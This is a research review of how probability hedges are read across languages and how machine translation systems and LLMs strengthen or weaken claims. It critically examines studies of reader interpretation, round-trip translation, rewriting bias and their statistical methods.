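Equivalent words in two languages often mean the same thing to their readers. Bocklisch and colleagues asked 147 German speakers to put a number on 12 probability phrases, and 21 Spanish speakers to do the same for the Spanish equivalents. For ten of the pairs, the average answers were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. The largest gap was between German *wahrscheinlich*, at 71.6%, and Spanish *probable*, at 59.1%. The Spanish sample was small, but this gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers deliberately chose fairly unambiguous words, so ordinary text may contain more mismatches.

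People who share a language differ far more than these averages do. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of "possible" have found meanings from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. Professional experience does not guarantee agreement. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites a survey in which 23 intelligence officers put different numbers on phrases common in intelligence reports. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) concludes that a table converting Dutch phrases into numbers is not feasible, because people agree only on extreme words such as "never" and "certain".

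The topic also affects how people interpret a hedge. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people thought "possible" meant a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although both conditions were equally common. This is probably because people expect speakers to soften bad news. If readers of the translation expect less softening than readers of the original, they may take a doctor's "possible" literally and underestimate the risk.

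### How much hedging readers expect

A hedge gives readers less information if writers also use it when they are sure. Suppose that writers in two languages are unsure of half their statements and hedge 90% of those. In one language, they also hedge 10% of the statements they are sure of, and in the other, 60%. (These numbers are invented.) In the first language, the probability that a hedged statement is one the writer is unsure of is

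0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%,

but in the second it is only

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%.

A reader of the second language has good reason to give a hedge less weight, so a word-for-word translation from the second language into the first will make the writer seem less sure than they were.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) summarises linguistic research showing that Japanese speakers routinely use weak expressions such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more strong expressions. English and French speakers tend to use moderate ones, such as "I'm pretty sure".

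### Hedges written by language models in five languages

Rathi and colleagues tested whether LLMs follow these habits. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. The models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and had to include an epistemic marker in each answer. The instructions contained ten sample answers, five certain and five uncertain, using phrases that people had suggested in each language. Three raters per language then judged whether GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty.

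GPT-4o's answers broadly matched the linguists' descriptions. In Japanese, 59% of its markers were weak. Strong markers made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. But these percentages exclude answers in which the model omitted the marker it was instructed to include. It included one in 77% of its Japanese answers and only 23% of its Mandarin ones, so weak markers appeared in about 45% of all its Japanese answers and strong ones in about 19% of all its Mandarin answers.

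The ratings also show how hard it is to find equivalent phrases. The raters classed German *Ich denke, dass es X ist* and French *Je pense que c'est X* ("I think it's X") as moderate, but the similar Japanese phrase *X da to omou* as weak. They classed "It is likely" as moderate and *Es ist wahrscheinlich* as weak. *Wahrscheinlich* may not be so weak, since Doupnik and Richter found no significant difference between German accountants' reading of it and Americans' reading of "probable". Each language had only three raters, so some of the differences may come from how they used the scale.

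When GPT-4o used strong markers, its answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% of the time in the other languages. Part of this gap comes from the model's higher overall accuracy in English rather than from its hedging. The questions in the other languages were machine translated, and people had corrected only the Japanese ones, so translation errors may have made some questions harder.

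### Do readers act on a hedge?

Rathi and colleagues also examined whether people rely on hedged answers. They recruited 45 English speakers who also spoke French, 45 who also spoke German, and 45 who also spoke Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models rarely produced weak markers in it. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?" Each question appeared above only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…". The participant chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the question later.

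The Japanese bilinguals relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, while French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. Japanese speakers being more trusting in general can't explain the Japanese result, because the same people read both languages. However, the hedges came from the models' own answers in each language and were not translations of each other, so the Japanese ones may simply have expressed more certainty than the English ones.

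Participants also relied more on strong markers in Japanese than in English. To estimate how often people would accept a wrong answer given with a strong marker, the researchers multiplied the share of such answers that people relied on by the share that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a strong marker that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
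| Answers with a strong marker that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The estimated risk is nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's frequent hedging in Japanese doesn't protect its users, because they discount the hedges. The experiment supports the claim that users discount the hedges, but the table cannot prove that the hedging fails to protect them, because it covers only answers with strong markers and ignores how often the model gives them. A Japanese user who sees few such answers could still accept fewer wrong answers overall than an English user. The calculation also combines reliance on geography answers with error rates from a different set of questions.

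### Hedges as ranges of probability

Someone who reads "probably" may have a range in mind, such as 55% to 80%, which a single number hides. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) therefore asked readers for ranges. They had GPT-5 mini write answers in seven languages at four levels of certainty, then selected 80 answers per language. Native speakers used two sliders to mark the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to give its answer of being correct.

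For each answer, the researchers combined the ranges into a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. If rater *i* chose the range from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, and *F* is the cumulative probability under the curve, they chose the α and β that maximise

Σ log[*F*(*u*ᵢ) − *F*(*l*ᵢ)].

This puts as much of the curve as possible inside the raters' ranges. The curve can be narrow if all the ranges overlap, but must be wider if some lie apart, because it then has to cover separate parts of the scale. Two hedges can therefore have the same average probability but different curves.

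| Language | Raters | Average range | Answers where ratings split into two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 38.7–61.3% | 13.75% |
| French | 10 | 37.2–62.5% | 5% |
| German | 10 | 36.5–60.8% | 3.75% |
| Hindi | 7 | 39.0–68.0% | 12.5% |
| Italian | 10 | 47.2–68.8% | 13.75% |
| Japanese | 9 | 34.3–59.9% | 25% |
| Mandarin | 8 | 41.3–65.6% | 1.25% |

The languages differed most at the ends of the scale. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the least certain answers than the other groups did, and Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to the most certain ones. At the moderate level, only two of the 21 language pairs differed significantly. Japanese raters also disagreed with each other most often. For a sentence meaning "I can't say for sure, but it may be A", some chose a probability near zero, while others chose a low to moderate one.

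These differences may lie in the phrases as well as in the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so its least certain Italian phrases may express more certainty than its least certain German ones. The quality check could also have hidden real differences. Terranova and colleagues excluded raters who gave a high-certainty answer a minimum below 40% or a low-certainty answer a maximum above 60%. This removes careless raters, but also anyone who really does read those phrases in an unusual way. They excluded three of the ten Hindi raters, two Mandarin raters and one Japanese rater, but none in the four European languages.

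The Japanese results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment. Japanese raters judged strongly worded answers to be less certain than raters in other languages did, yet Japanese bilinguals relied on such answers more in Japanese than in English. The two studies used different phrases and different people. They also set different tasks, since the raters judged how sure the AI sounded, while the bilinguals decided whether to use its answer. A reader may notice a hedge, regard it as ordinary politeness and use the answer anyway.

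### Testing a translation on its readers

A program that only checks whether each hedge has an equivalent would accept *kěnéng* for "likely", even though Chinese readers took it to mean 50%. Terranova and colleagues built a tool that might do better. It estimates the probability range of a new phrase from people's ratings of the most similar phrases. Its estimates of the mean differ from human ratings by an average of 7.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to catch *bù kěnéng* ("impossible") used for "unlikely", but not the 5.5-point difference between American and German readers of "virtually certain". The tool also measures similarity with a multilingual language model, which the researchers acknowledge may impose English meanings on other languages. It could therefore accept a dictionary equivalent that readers interpret differently.

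None of these studies tested machine translations, but the accounting study's design could be used to do so. One group would read the original sentences, another the machine translations, and a third, fluent in both languages, would read both. Each group would give a probability range and decide whether to act on the claim, since the Japanese results suggest that the two responses can differ. The data would help translators who want to adapt hedges to their readers instead of preserving each one.

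Bilingual readers alone would not be enough to test whether a translated hedge keeps its meaning. The German accountants who compared both versions rated *so gut wie sicher* as more certain than "virtually certain", so they might well have rejected it as too strong. Yet German readers assigned it almost exactly the same probability as American readers assigned to the English phrase.

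## Whether machine translation strengthens or weakens claims

Translating *könnte* as "will" makes a claim too strong, but such errors don't make texts more certain overall if the system weakens claims just as often. Researchers therefore have to count shifts in both directions. In the most direct test, GPT-4o strengthened claims slightly more often than it weakened them, but the measurement has several weak points.

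### Seventeen round trips

Chechelnitsky, Lakshmy and colleagues, in *CONFI-Lingual*, used round-trip translation, so that they could compare two English versions of each sentence. They worked in five steps:

1. They took English phrases that express confidence, such as "It's likely that the answer is". Kaitlyn Zhou, one of the co-authors, had already measured with other colleagues what percentage of people would rely on an AI's answer containing each phrase.
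2. They prompted a language model to complete the phrases with fun facts, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's the case that honey actually never spoils."
3. They trained a scorer on these sentences. It converts a sentence into a list of numbers and uses them to predict how many people would rely on it.
4. GPT-4o translated sentences of this kind into 17 languages and, with a second prompt, back into English.
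5. They scored the original and the back-translation and compared the two scores.

The languages ranged from Arabic and Mandarin, which have plenty of training text, to Quechua and Scottish Gaelic, which have little. Each language had 210 round trips, for a total of 3,570.

Chechelnitsky and colleagues counted a shift in certainty if the two scores differed by more than 0.0321 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a difference of about three in every hundred people relying on the sentence. By this measure, certainty stayed about the same in 74.6% of the round trips, rose in 15.2% and fell in 10.2%.

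### The result for 1,000 sentences

At these rates, 746 of 1,000 translated sentences would be about as certain as the originals, 152 would be stronger and 102 weaker. About 60% of the shifts would therefore be toward greater certainty. Stronger sentences would outnumber weaker ones by only 50, but an editor who wants every claim to keep its original strength would have to correct 254 sentences.

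These sentences would all contain an expression of confidence. If only one in five news sentences contained one, and GPT-4o treated them the same way, 1,000 news sentences would include about 30 strengthened claims and 20 weakened ones.

The 746 unchanged sentences are not good evidence that GPT-4o preserves certainty well, because the threshold of 0.0321 is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their spread. If every difference had been ten times as large, the threshold would also have been ten times as large, and the same 746 sentences would have counted as unchanged. In any bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about 68% of the values fall within one standard deviation. The imbalance between increases and decreases is more informative.

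### Problems with the measurement

The formula in *CONFI-Lingual* subtracts the score of the back-translation from the score of the original, so a strengthened claim would have a negative result. But Chechelnitsky and colleagues treat positive results as increases in certainty. If they calculated the differences as printed, their finding is reversed, and GPT-4o weakened more claims than it strengthened. A misprint is more likely. In one of their examples, "I'm pretty certain it's" came back from Kannada as "it may be surprising that", and they describe this as a decrease, which fits a subtraction in the other direction.

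The Kannada example also shows how the scorer can go wrong. "It may be surprising that bananas are berries" takes for granted that bananas are berries, because "may" applies only to the surprise. The claim is at least as strong as in "I'm pretty certain it's the case that bananas are berries", yet the scorer gave the new wording a lower score.

When Chechelnitsky and colleagues tested the scorer on phrases it had not seen in training, its average error was 0.314, nearly ten times the threshold for a shift. Random errors of that size in both scores would have made the differences vary about 15 times as much as they did. So either most of the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, or the two figures are on different scales. Cancelling is plausible because an original and its back-translation are often nearly identical.

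The scorer's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual reliance (*r* = 0.907), so it can separate confident phrases from doubtful ones. But the study depends on much finer distinctions between similar wordings of the same sentence, and Chechelnitsky and colleagues did not check these against human judgements. The scorer also rates the whole sentence, so replacing a noun with a synonym could change the score slightly without changing how certain the sentence is.

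The statistical test is less convincing than it looks, too. It compares the number of increases with the number of decreases:

χ² = (increases − decreases)² / (increases + decreases)

The rounded percentages correspond to about 543 increases and 364 decreases, which gives a χ² of about 35. *CONFI-Lingual* reports 39.984, a difference too large to come from rounding. Both values are far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, but the test assumes that the 3,570 results are independent. They are not independent if, as appears to be the case, the same 210 sentences were translated into all 17 languages. A phrase that GPT-4o tends to strengthen could then count up to 17 times. If every sentence behaved identically in every language, there would be only 210 independent results and χ² would drop to about 2. A χ² corrected for this repetition would fall somewhere between that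 extreme and the uncorrected value.

### Which languages showed the tilt

Chechelnitsky and colleagues also tested each language separately, with its own threshold. Increases significantly outnumbered decreases in ten of the 17 languages.

| Relation to English | Significantly more increases | No significant tilt towards increases |
|---|---|---|
| Related (Indo-European) | Belarusian, Greek, Latvian, Marathi, Portuguese, Russian, Scottish Gaelic | Nepali |
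| Unrelated | Arabic, Finnish, Kannada | Indonesian, Japanese, Kazakh, Mandarin, Quechua, Telugu |

They conclude that strengthening is more likely in languages that are less similar to English, but their results suggest the opposite. Seven of the eight related languages showed a tilt toward strengthening, compared with three of the nine unrelated ones. The languages without the tilt also differ more from English in sentence structure, with an average distance of 0.44 on their scale, compared with 0.28 for the languages with it. The amount of available text made little difference. The tilt appeared in three of the five languages with the most text, three of the six in the middle and four of the six with the least.

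The seven languages may still have a small tilt. Each has 210 sentences, and about a quarter of them shifted, which leaves only about 53 shifts per language. With so few shifts, a 60–40 split like the overall one would not be statistically significant.

A round trip also cannot show which of the two translations caused a change. If "I'm pretty certain" comes back weaker from Kannada, GPT-4o may have weakened it when translating it into Kannada or when translating it back into English. Two errors can cancel out. If GPT-4o translated "likely" as the weaker *kěnéng* and then translated that back as "likely", the sentence would count as unchanged.

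### Certainty and quality scores

Many companies use quality estimation to decide which machine translations a person should check. Chechelnitsky and colleagues therefore examined whether translations with low COMETKiwi quality scores were also the ones where certainty shifted. The comparison covered six languages, three with a significant tilt and three without. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect relationship, and 0 would mean none.

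| Language | Correlation of quality score with signed change in certainty | Correlation of quality score with size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | −0.020 | 0.091 |
| Japanese | −0.022 | 0.115 |
| Kazakh | −0.060 | 0.071 |
| Latvian | −0.053 | 0.050 |
| Nepali | 0.079 | 0.099 |
| Scottish Gaelic | −0.045 | 0.015 |

None of these correlations is significant. Even the largest, 0.115, would mean the quality score accounts for just over 1% of the variation in the size of the change. The correlations with size are all positive, so translations with better scores changed slightly more, if anything. An editor who checked only the sentences with the lowest scores would probably find no more shifted claims than one who chose sentences at random.

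This is consistent with COMETKiwi's good results on ACES, where it compared translations of the same sentence. When it scores different sentences, a rare word or an awkward phrase can affect the score much more than a missing "probably".

However, COMETKiwi scored only the translation out of English, while the change in certainty was measured over the whole round trip. If GPT-4o strengthened a claim when translating back into English, that could not have lowered the score of the first translation, so the comparison may understate how well COMETKiwi detects such changes. A better test would measure the score and the change in certainty on the same translation.

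Quality scores and other measures of a text can also favour different systems. For *GenAIese*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM, translate 11 academic papers from English into Chinese. The quality metric COMETKiwi gave DeepSeek-V3 the higher average score, 0.779 against 0.766, but GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. The researchers didn't count hedges, so neither result shows which system handled them better.

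### Counting hedges and boosters

A simpler method is to mark every hedge and booster in a text and check how the system translates each one. Bellés-Calvera and Caro Quintana (2022), in *Is academic discourse accurate when supported by machine translation?*, did this with recordings of two seminars at a Spanish university, one in history and one in psychology. The speakers switched between English, Spanish and Catalan. They found 194 hedges in the seminars. Their breakdown by language adds up to 82 boosters, but the total they print is 89. They then translated the transcripts with DeepL and Google Translate.

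Both systems translated about 95% of the hedges and 97% of the boosters correctly, so each made roughly ten errors with hedges and two or three with boosters. Some errors had little to do with certainty. For example, DeepL translated a student's *no lo tengo muy claro* ("I'm not really sure about it") as "I don't have it very clear". This is poor English, but readers can still tell that the student is unsure.

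The researchers' broad definition of a hedge makes the 95% hard to interpret. Their most frequent English hedge is "think", which they count even in "What do you think is Neurotechnology?", where the lecturer asks a question rather than weakens a claim. They also count "want", "idea", "any", and the "can" in "you can discuss", where it gives permission. Systems rarely mistranslate such common words, and a mistake would seldom change how certain a claim sounds.

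How a study defines boosters can even determine whether a change counts as strengthening or weakening a claim. In one seminar, the lecturer said that a video *muestra un poquito* (literally "shows a little") how museums organise an exhibition. DeepL left out *un poquito*. Bellés-Calvera and Caro Quintana class the phrase as a booster, so by their count the translation lost some emphasis. But "a little" makes the statement more modest, so omitting it makes the claim slightly stronger.

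Comparing totals is even less reliable. According to *Linguistic Features of Genre and Method Variation in Translation* (2017), German texts by human translators contained more modal verbs than machine translations did. Some of the missing verbs may have been hedges, but others may have expressed duty or ability. A system can also leave out whole passages. In tests by Zou and colleagues, translations by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, contained only about 60% as many words as the average for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They would probably have contained fewer hedges too, even if every remaining claim had kept its hedges.

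### Certainty shifts in academic abstracts

Sainz and Bove (2026), in *Discurso académico, traducción automática y evaluación de la calidad*, compared two neural systems with two LLMs on abstracts of linguistics papers, ten in Spanish and ten in Italian. In April 2025, they had each system translate every abstract into the other language, then marked the errors by hand. They called an error critical if it changed the meaning but read so plausibly that only someone who checked the original would notice.

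| System | All errors | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 29 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | 56 | 20 |
| DeepL | 90 | 25 |
| Google Translate | 127 | 36 |

Many certainty shifts would be critical errors by this definition, since "is" reads as smoothly as "may be". But Sainz and Bove sorted errors into categories such as terminology and accuracy, with none for certainty, so the table doesn't show whether LLMs also caused fewer certainty shifts. The sentences they print include shifts in both directions:

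| Original (in English) | Translation (in English) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an innovative use of quotation marks? | DeepL: there is an innovative use of quotation marks | A question becomes a statement |
| A difference emerges | DeepSeek: significant differences are observed | Stronger |
| Largely neglected | DeepSeek: practically neglected | Stronger |
| This paper seeks to contribute to the understanding of the phenomenon | ChatGPT-4o: it seeks to offer food for thought on the phenomenon | Weaker |

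The first error occurred because DeepL left out the question marks. Spanish and Italian questions can have the same word order as statements, so a question the researchers had only set out to investigate read as a finding.

Adding the phrase "significant differences" is risky because readers of a research abstract may assume that the differences passed a statistical test. DeepSeek also ended another abstract with an invented sentence praising the study's "significant contribution". Sainz and Bove counted that sentence as a serious error, but they treated the variations on "largely neglected" and "contribute to the understanding" as acceptable differences in style, so their error counts leave out some changes in the strength of a claim.

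All four systems kept the hedge in an Italian sentence saying that something *può* ("may") be negligible for less advanced learners. The two LLMs heavily rephrased the rest of the sentence but still wrote *puede*, the Spanish equivalent. These few sentences come from 20 abstracts and were chosen to illustrate other points, so they can't show which kind of shift is more common.

*The Pen is Mightier Than the Algorithm?* (Huang, Yao and Li, 2026) compared translations of Chinese research abstracts by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 with published human translations. It measured vocabulary, sentence structure and how well the sentences were linked, but not hedging. The LLMs used more varied words but fewer subordinate clauses. English writers often hedge with a main clause that introduces a subordinate one, as in "it seems that prices fell", so the LLMs could have left out some hedges of this kind. They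 could equally have reworded them, as in "prices seem to have fallen", which is just as cautious.

### Machine and human translators compared

*Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026) compares how human translators and GPT-4 handled modality when translating 50 Hong Kong judgments from Chinese into English. GPT-4 kept the basic patterns and mostly followed the norms of legal translation, but it changed modality more often than the human translators did and used a narrower range of expressions.

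The comparison is fair, because both translated the same texts, but more changes in modality don't necessarily mean more overstated claims. Su, Kwok and Liu counted changes of three kinds:

- in category, for example from likelihood to duty;
- in value, meaning strength, for example from "may" to "must";
- in orientation, for example from "I think" to "it is likely", which presents a personal judgement as an impersonal one.

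Only the second kind necessarily changes the strength, which it can increase or decrease. Some of the changes concern rights and duties rather than certainty.

Two studies of human translation between Chinese and English found opposite effects on the strength of claims. Huang and Li (2023), in *Translatorial voice through modal stance*, found that research abstracts became stronger when people translated them from Chinese into English, because weak modal expressions disappeared. *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Modality Shifts in English-to-Chinese Courtroom Translation* reports that speakers' statements became weaker and less explicit in Chinese, because strong and medium-strength expressions disappeared. Only a small proportion of the expressions changed.

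| Study | Translator | Languages | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chechelnitsky and colleagues | GPT-4o | English to 17 languages and back | Predicted reliance on each sentence | 15.2% stronger, 10.2% weaker |
| Su, Kwok and Liu | GPT-4 and people | Chinese to English | Changes in modality | More changes by GPT-4 |
| Sainz and Bove | Two neural systems and two LLMs | Spanish to Italian, Italian to Spanish | Errors of all kinds | Examples of stronger and weaker claims |
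| Bellés-Calvera and Caro Quintana | DeepL and Google Translate | Between English, Spanish and Catalan | Hedges and boosters translated correctly | About 95% and 97% |
| *Linguistic Features of Genre and Method Variation in Translation* | Machines and people | Into German | Frequency of modal verbs | Fewer in machine translations |
| Huang and Li | People | Chinese to English | Changes in modality | Stronger |
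| *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Modality Shifts in English-to-Chinese Courtroom Translation* | People | English to Chinese | Changes in modality | Weaker |

Of the machine translation studies in the table, only the round-trip study gives rates for both stronger and weaker claims. Its result is consistent with *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which reports that models strengthen claims when they rewrite English texts. However, the round-trip study tested trivia sentences on a single model, which newer ones have since replaced.

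The two human studies suggest why there may be no single answer. In both, translators mainly dropped modal expressions. Dropping a hedge such as "possibly" strengthens a claim, whereas dropping a booster such as "certainly" can weaken it. Suppose a machine translation system drops one in ten of each. In a cautious medical article with 80 hedges and 20 boosters, it would drop eight hedges and two boosters, making the article sound more certain. In a lawyer's speech with those numbers reversed, it would drop two hedges and eight boosters, making the speech sound less certain.

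The mix of weak and strong phrases could have affected the GPT-4o result in a similar way. If the model tends to replace unusual expressions with more common ones, the weakest phrases will usually get stronger and the strongest weaker. A set with more weak phrases than strong ones would then show more increases in certainty than decreases, even if GPT-4o had no general tendency to strengthen claims. Chechelnitsky and colleagues could check this by reporting the results separately for weak and strong phrases.

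The direction of translation may also matter. If GPT-4o behaved like the human translators, it would weaken some claims when translating into Chinese and strengthen some when translating back, so the changes would partly cancel out in a round trip. Mandarin is one of the seven languages without a significant tilt, which fits that pattern, though a small sample could produce the same result. Someone reading an English medical leaflet in Chinese sees only the first translation.

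## Why certainty shifts and what reduces the shift

A claim can sound more or less certain in translation for several reasons. The target language may have no matching form, or the system may have learned from translations that already contained such shifts. The software that picks the words may favour common ones, training on human preferences may have discouraged hedging, and the model may capture the meaning of hedges only roughly. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict shifts in different places.

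### No matching form in the target language

If certainty shifts because one language lacks a form the other has, the shifts should cluster at particular words and endings, such as Turkish *-mIş*, and claims whose certainty markers have close equivalents should keep their strength. A better model would then help only where the context supplies the information the target language requires.

Korean has four endings that correspond to English "whether". Lee, Kang and Song, in *Assessing GPT models’ Sensitivity to Epistemic Meanings in Korean Periphrastic Construction*, describe *-nci* and *-lci* as ordinary question endings, while *-nka* and *-lkka* express weaker commitment and a sense of conjecture. All four can be used in the Korean for "I wonder whether Minci will come to school tomorrow". A system translating this sentence into Korean has to choose how much conjecture to express. A system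 translating the Korean into English will probably write "whether" in every case, so the English loses the difference in commitment.

When the target language lacks a form, a shift in certainty is likely but not inevitable, because a translator can use a different construction. *No more rage against the machine* (Loock, 2020) gives an example from eTranslation, the European Commission's system. It translated the opening of "there is no evidence to suggest that the level of violence has changed" as *rien n'indique que* ("nothing indicates that"), which is about as cautious as the English.

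Such restructuring is hard for machine translation systems, however. Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, compared human and machine translations of a million sentences each from English into French, German and Chinese. For most of the common ways human translators depart from the source's structure, the machine translations of those sentences were worse than average. They studied grammar, not certainty, but hedges that need restructuring would be among the difficult cases.

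Missing forms can't explain every shift in certainty. In the round-trip study, GPT-4o's tendency to strengthen claims appeared more often in languages related to English, which share more of its forms. LLMs also change the certainty of English sentences when they rewrite them in English, even though every hedge in the original is still available.

### The same shift without a change of language

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five LLMs rewrite single English sentences, 397 of them research findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports. The team chose 400 of the X-ray sentences because they contained an epistemic marker. The models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients.

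A sixth LLM, gpt-5.4-mini, acted as judge. It saw each original and its rewrite without being told which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. It then repeated the comparison in reverse order. If it chose a different text each time, the researchers counted the certainty as unchanged. They counted any consistent difference, even a slight one, as distortion.

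The table shows the percentage of rewrites with distorted certainty. The last two columns show how many times certainty rose for each time it fell.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: plain language | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
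| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Distortion ranged from 12.5% to 75.3%. Claude, Gemini and Qwen were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it in both science and radiology. Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science but lowered it more often on radiology.

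In one radiology example, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size". In the news task, Claude and Gemini often replaced the original hedges with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept phrases such as "We find" and changed certainty less often.

Belem and colleagues also compared equally large groups of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences. On the science sentences, every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the weak claims but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the strong ones. Claude and Gemini even strengthened about 20% of the claims that were already strong. So a preference for common wording, which may have skewed the round-trip results, can't fully explain these results.

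### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare certainty in 240 pairs of texts. The people often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's α of only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore at least as good as one person at this task.

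People disagree most about whether certainty has changed at all. In a separate check, three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs in which an LLM had deliberately raised, lowered or preserved the certainty. On the same kind of scale, their agreement was about 0.74 for pairs with a deliberate change but only 0.22 for pairs meant to be equal. This disagreement makes the total distortion rates less reliable than the direction of the shifts. A stricter definition of "unchanged" would lower every figure in the table, but random mistakes by the judge should not favour increases over decreases.

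Some of the judge's decisions are questionable. In one case, a radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude on this study", and a model rewrote this for patients to say that the scan made it hard to tell whether there was any fluid. The judge called the rewrite clearly more certain, though both sentences leave open whether there was fluid.

When Belem and colleagues tested more models, the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also scored its own rewrites. It had the lowest distortion of the eight models in both tasks, at 39.5% for science news and 11.1% for radiology paraphrases. An older automatic scorer ranked the three GPT models in the same order, which makes it less likely that the judge's scores were biased towards its own rewrites.

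For whole abstracts and radiology reports, the judge first had to find the rewritten version of each claim. In abstracts, it found distortion in 15% to 25% of claims, with 3 to 11 increases in certainty for every decrease. In radiology reports, it found distortion in 2% to 5% of sentences. The researchers have not yet checked this longer procedure against human judgements. If the figures are accurate, distortion is less frequent in longer texts than in isolated sentences, but in abstracts it is more skewed towards increases.

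### Training translations that already shift certainty

A system that learns from human translations should reproduce the translators' habits. If translators into English usually drop *-mIş*, the system should drop it too, and if translators in another field add "probably", so should the system. If this explanation is right, the shifts should vary by language and genre, with no general bias toward certainty.

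Training texts contain many small mismatches in meaning. Briakou and Carpuat (2021), in *Beyond Noise*, worked with WikiMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs that software had extracted from Wikipedia. In a random sample, 40% of the English-French pairs differed slightly in meaning. The researchers trained French-to-English systems on pairs that matched, then deliberately damaged some of the pairs and trained new systems:

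| Damage to the training pairs | BLEU, 20% of pairs damaged | BLEU, 50% of pairs damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase replaced | 30.82 | 30.40 |
| Phrase deleted from one side | 30.62 | 28.95 |
| Word replaced with a broader or narrower one | 30.49 | 25.04 |

When Briakou and Carpuat deleted random phrases in a fifth of the training pairs, the BLEU score fell by less than 0.3 points from 30.89. Of the kinds of damage they tested, a deleted phrase most resembles a missing "probably". Developers who rely on BLEU could therefore train a system on many translations with missing hedges and hardly notice. But Briakou and Carpuat did not target hedges or count them in the output, so they did not show that a system learns to omit them.

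LLMs also learn from translations. For *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three professional translators examined 500 examples from the training data for ALMA, a family of LLMs specialised in translation. In 40.4% of the English-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-English ones, unnatural wording made up more than a fifth of the text. Most of the problems came from translating too literally.

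Literal training translations should, if anything, protect hedges, because a translator who follows the source word for word will translate "perhaps", even if the result is clumsy. The overly literal translation that Li and colleagues measured is therefore poor evidence that models learn certainty shifts from their training translations, though it does show that models pick up habits from those translations.

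LLMs may also have learned conventions from texts that are not translations. Earlier studies found that about 30% of scientific findings became stronger when people reported them in the media. A model trained on a lot of science journalism may apply its style when asked for a news article. But when comparing news sentences with the original findings, the judge found distortion in 23.9% of those written by people and 44.3% to 75.3% of those written by the models. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and aims, but it suggests that the models did more than copy the average journalist.

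### Decoding that favours common, plain wording

Decoding is the step in which software turns a model's probabilities into words. If decoding causes the shift in certainty, rare markers should disappear more often than common ones, and drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities should restore some of the rare ones.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) compares beam search, which keeps the most likely unfinished translations, with random sampling in German-to-English systems that had the same BLEU score. Sampling produced "she" in 35% of the places where the human translation had it, while beam search did so in only 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Rare words in general also fared worse with beam search. "Reportedly" is far rarer than "she", so beam search could omit it too, but the experiment did not cover hedges.

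Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2019) found a similar loss of variety in translations of European Parliament debates. The systems used frequent words more often, and rare words less often, than human translators did. *Machine Translationese* (2021) points out that a system that doesn't distinguish between synonyms may settle on the most frequent one. Little changes if "presumably" becomes "probably", and the claim gets stronger only if the most frequent wording has no hedge.

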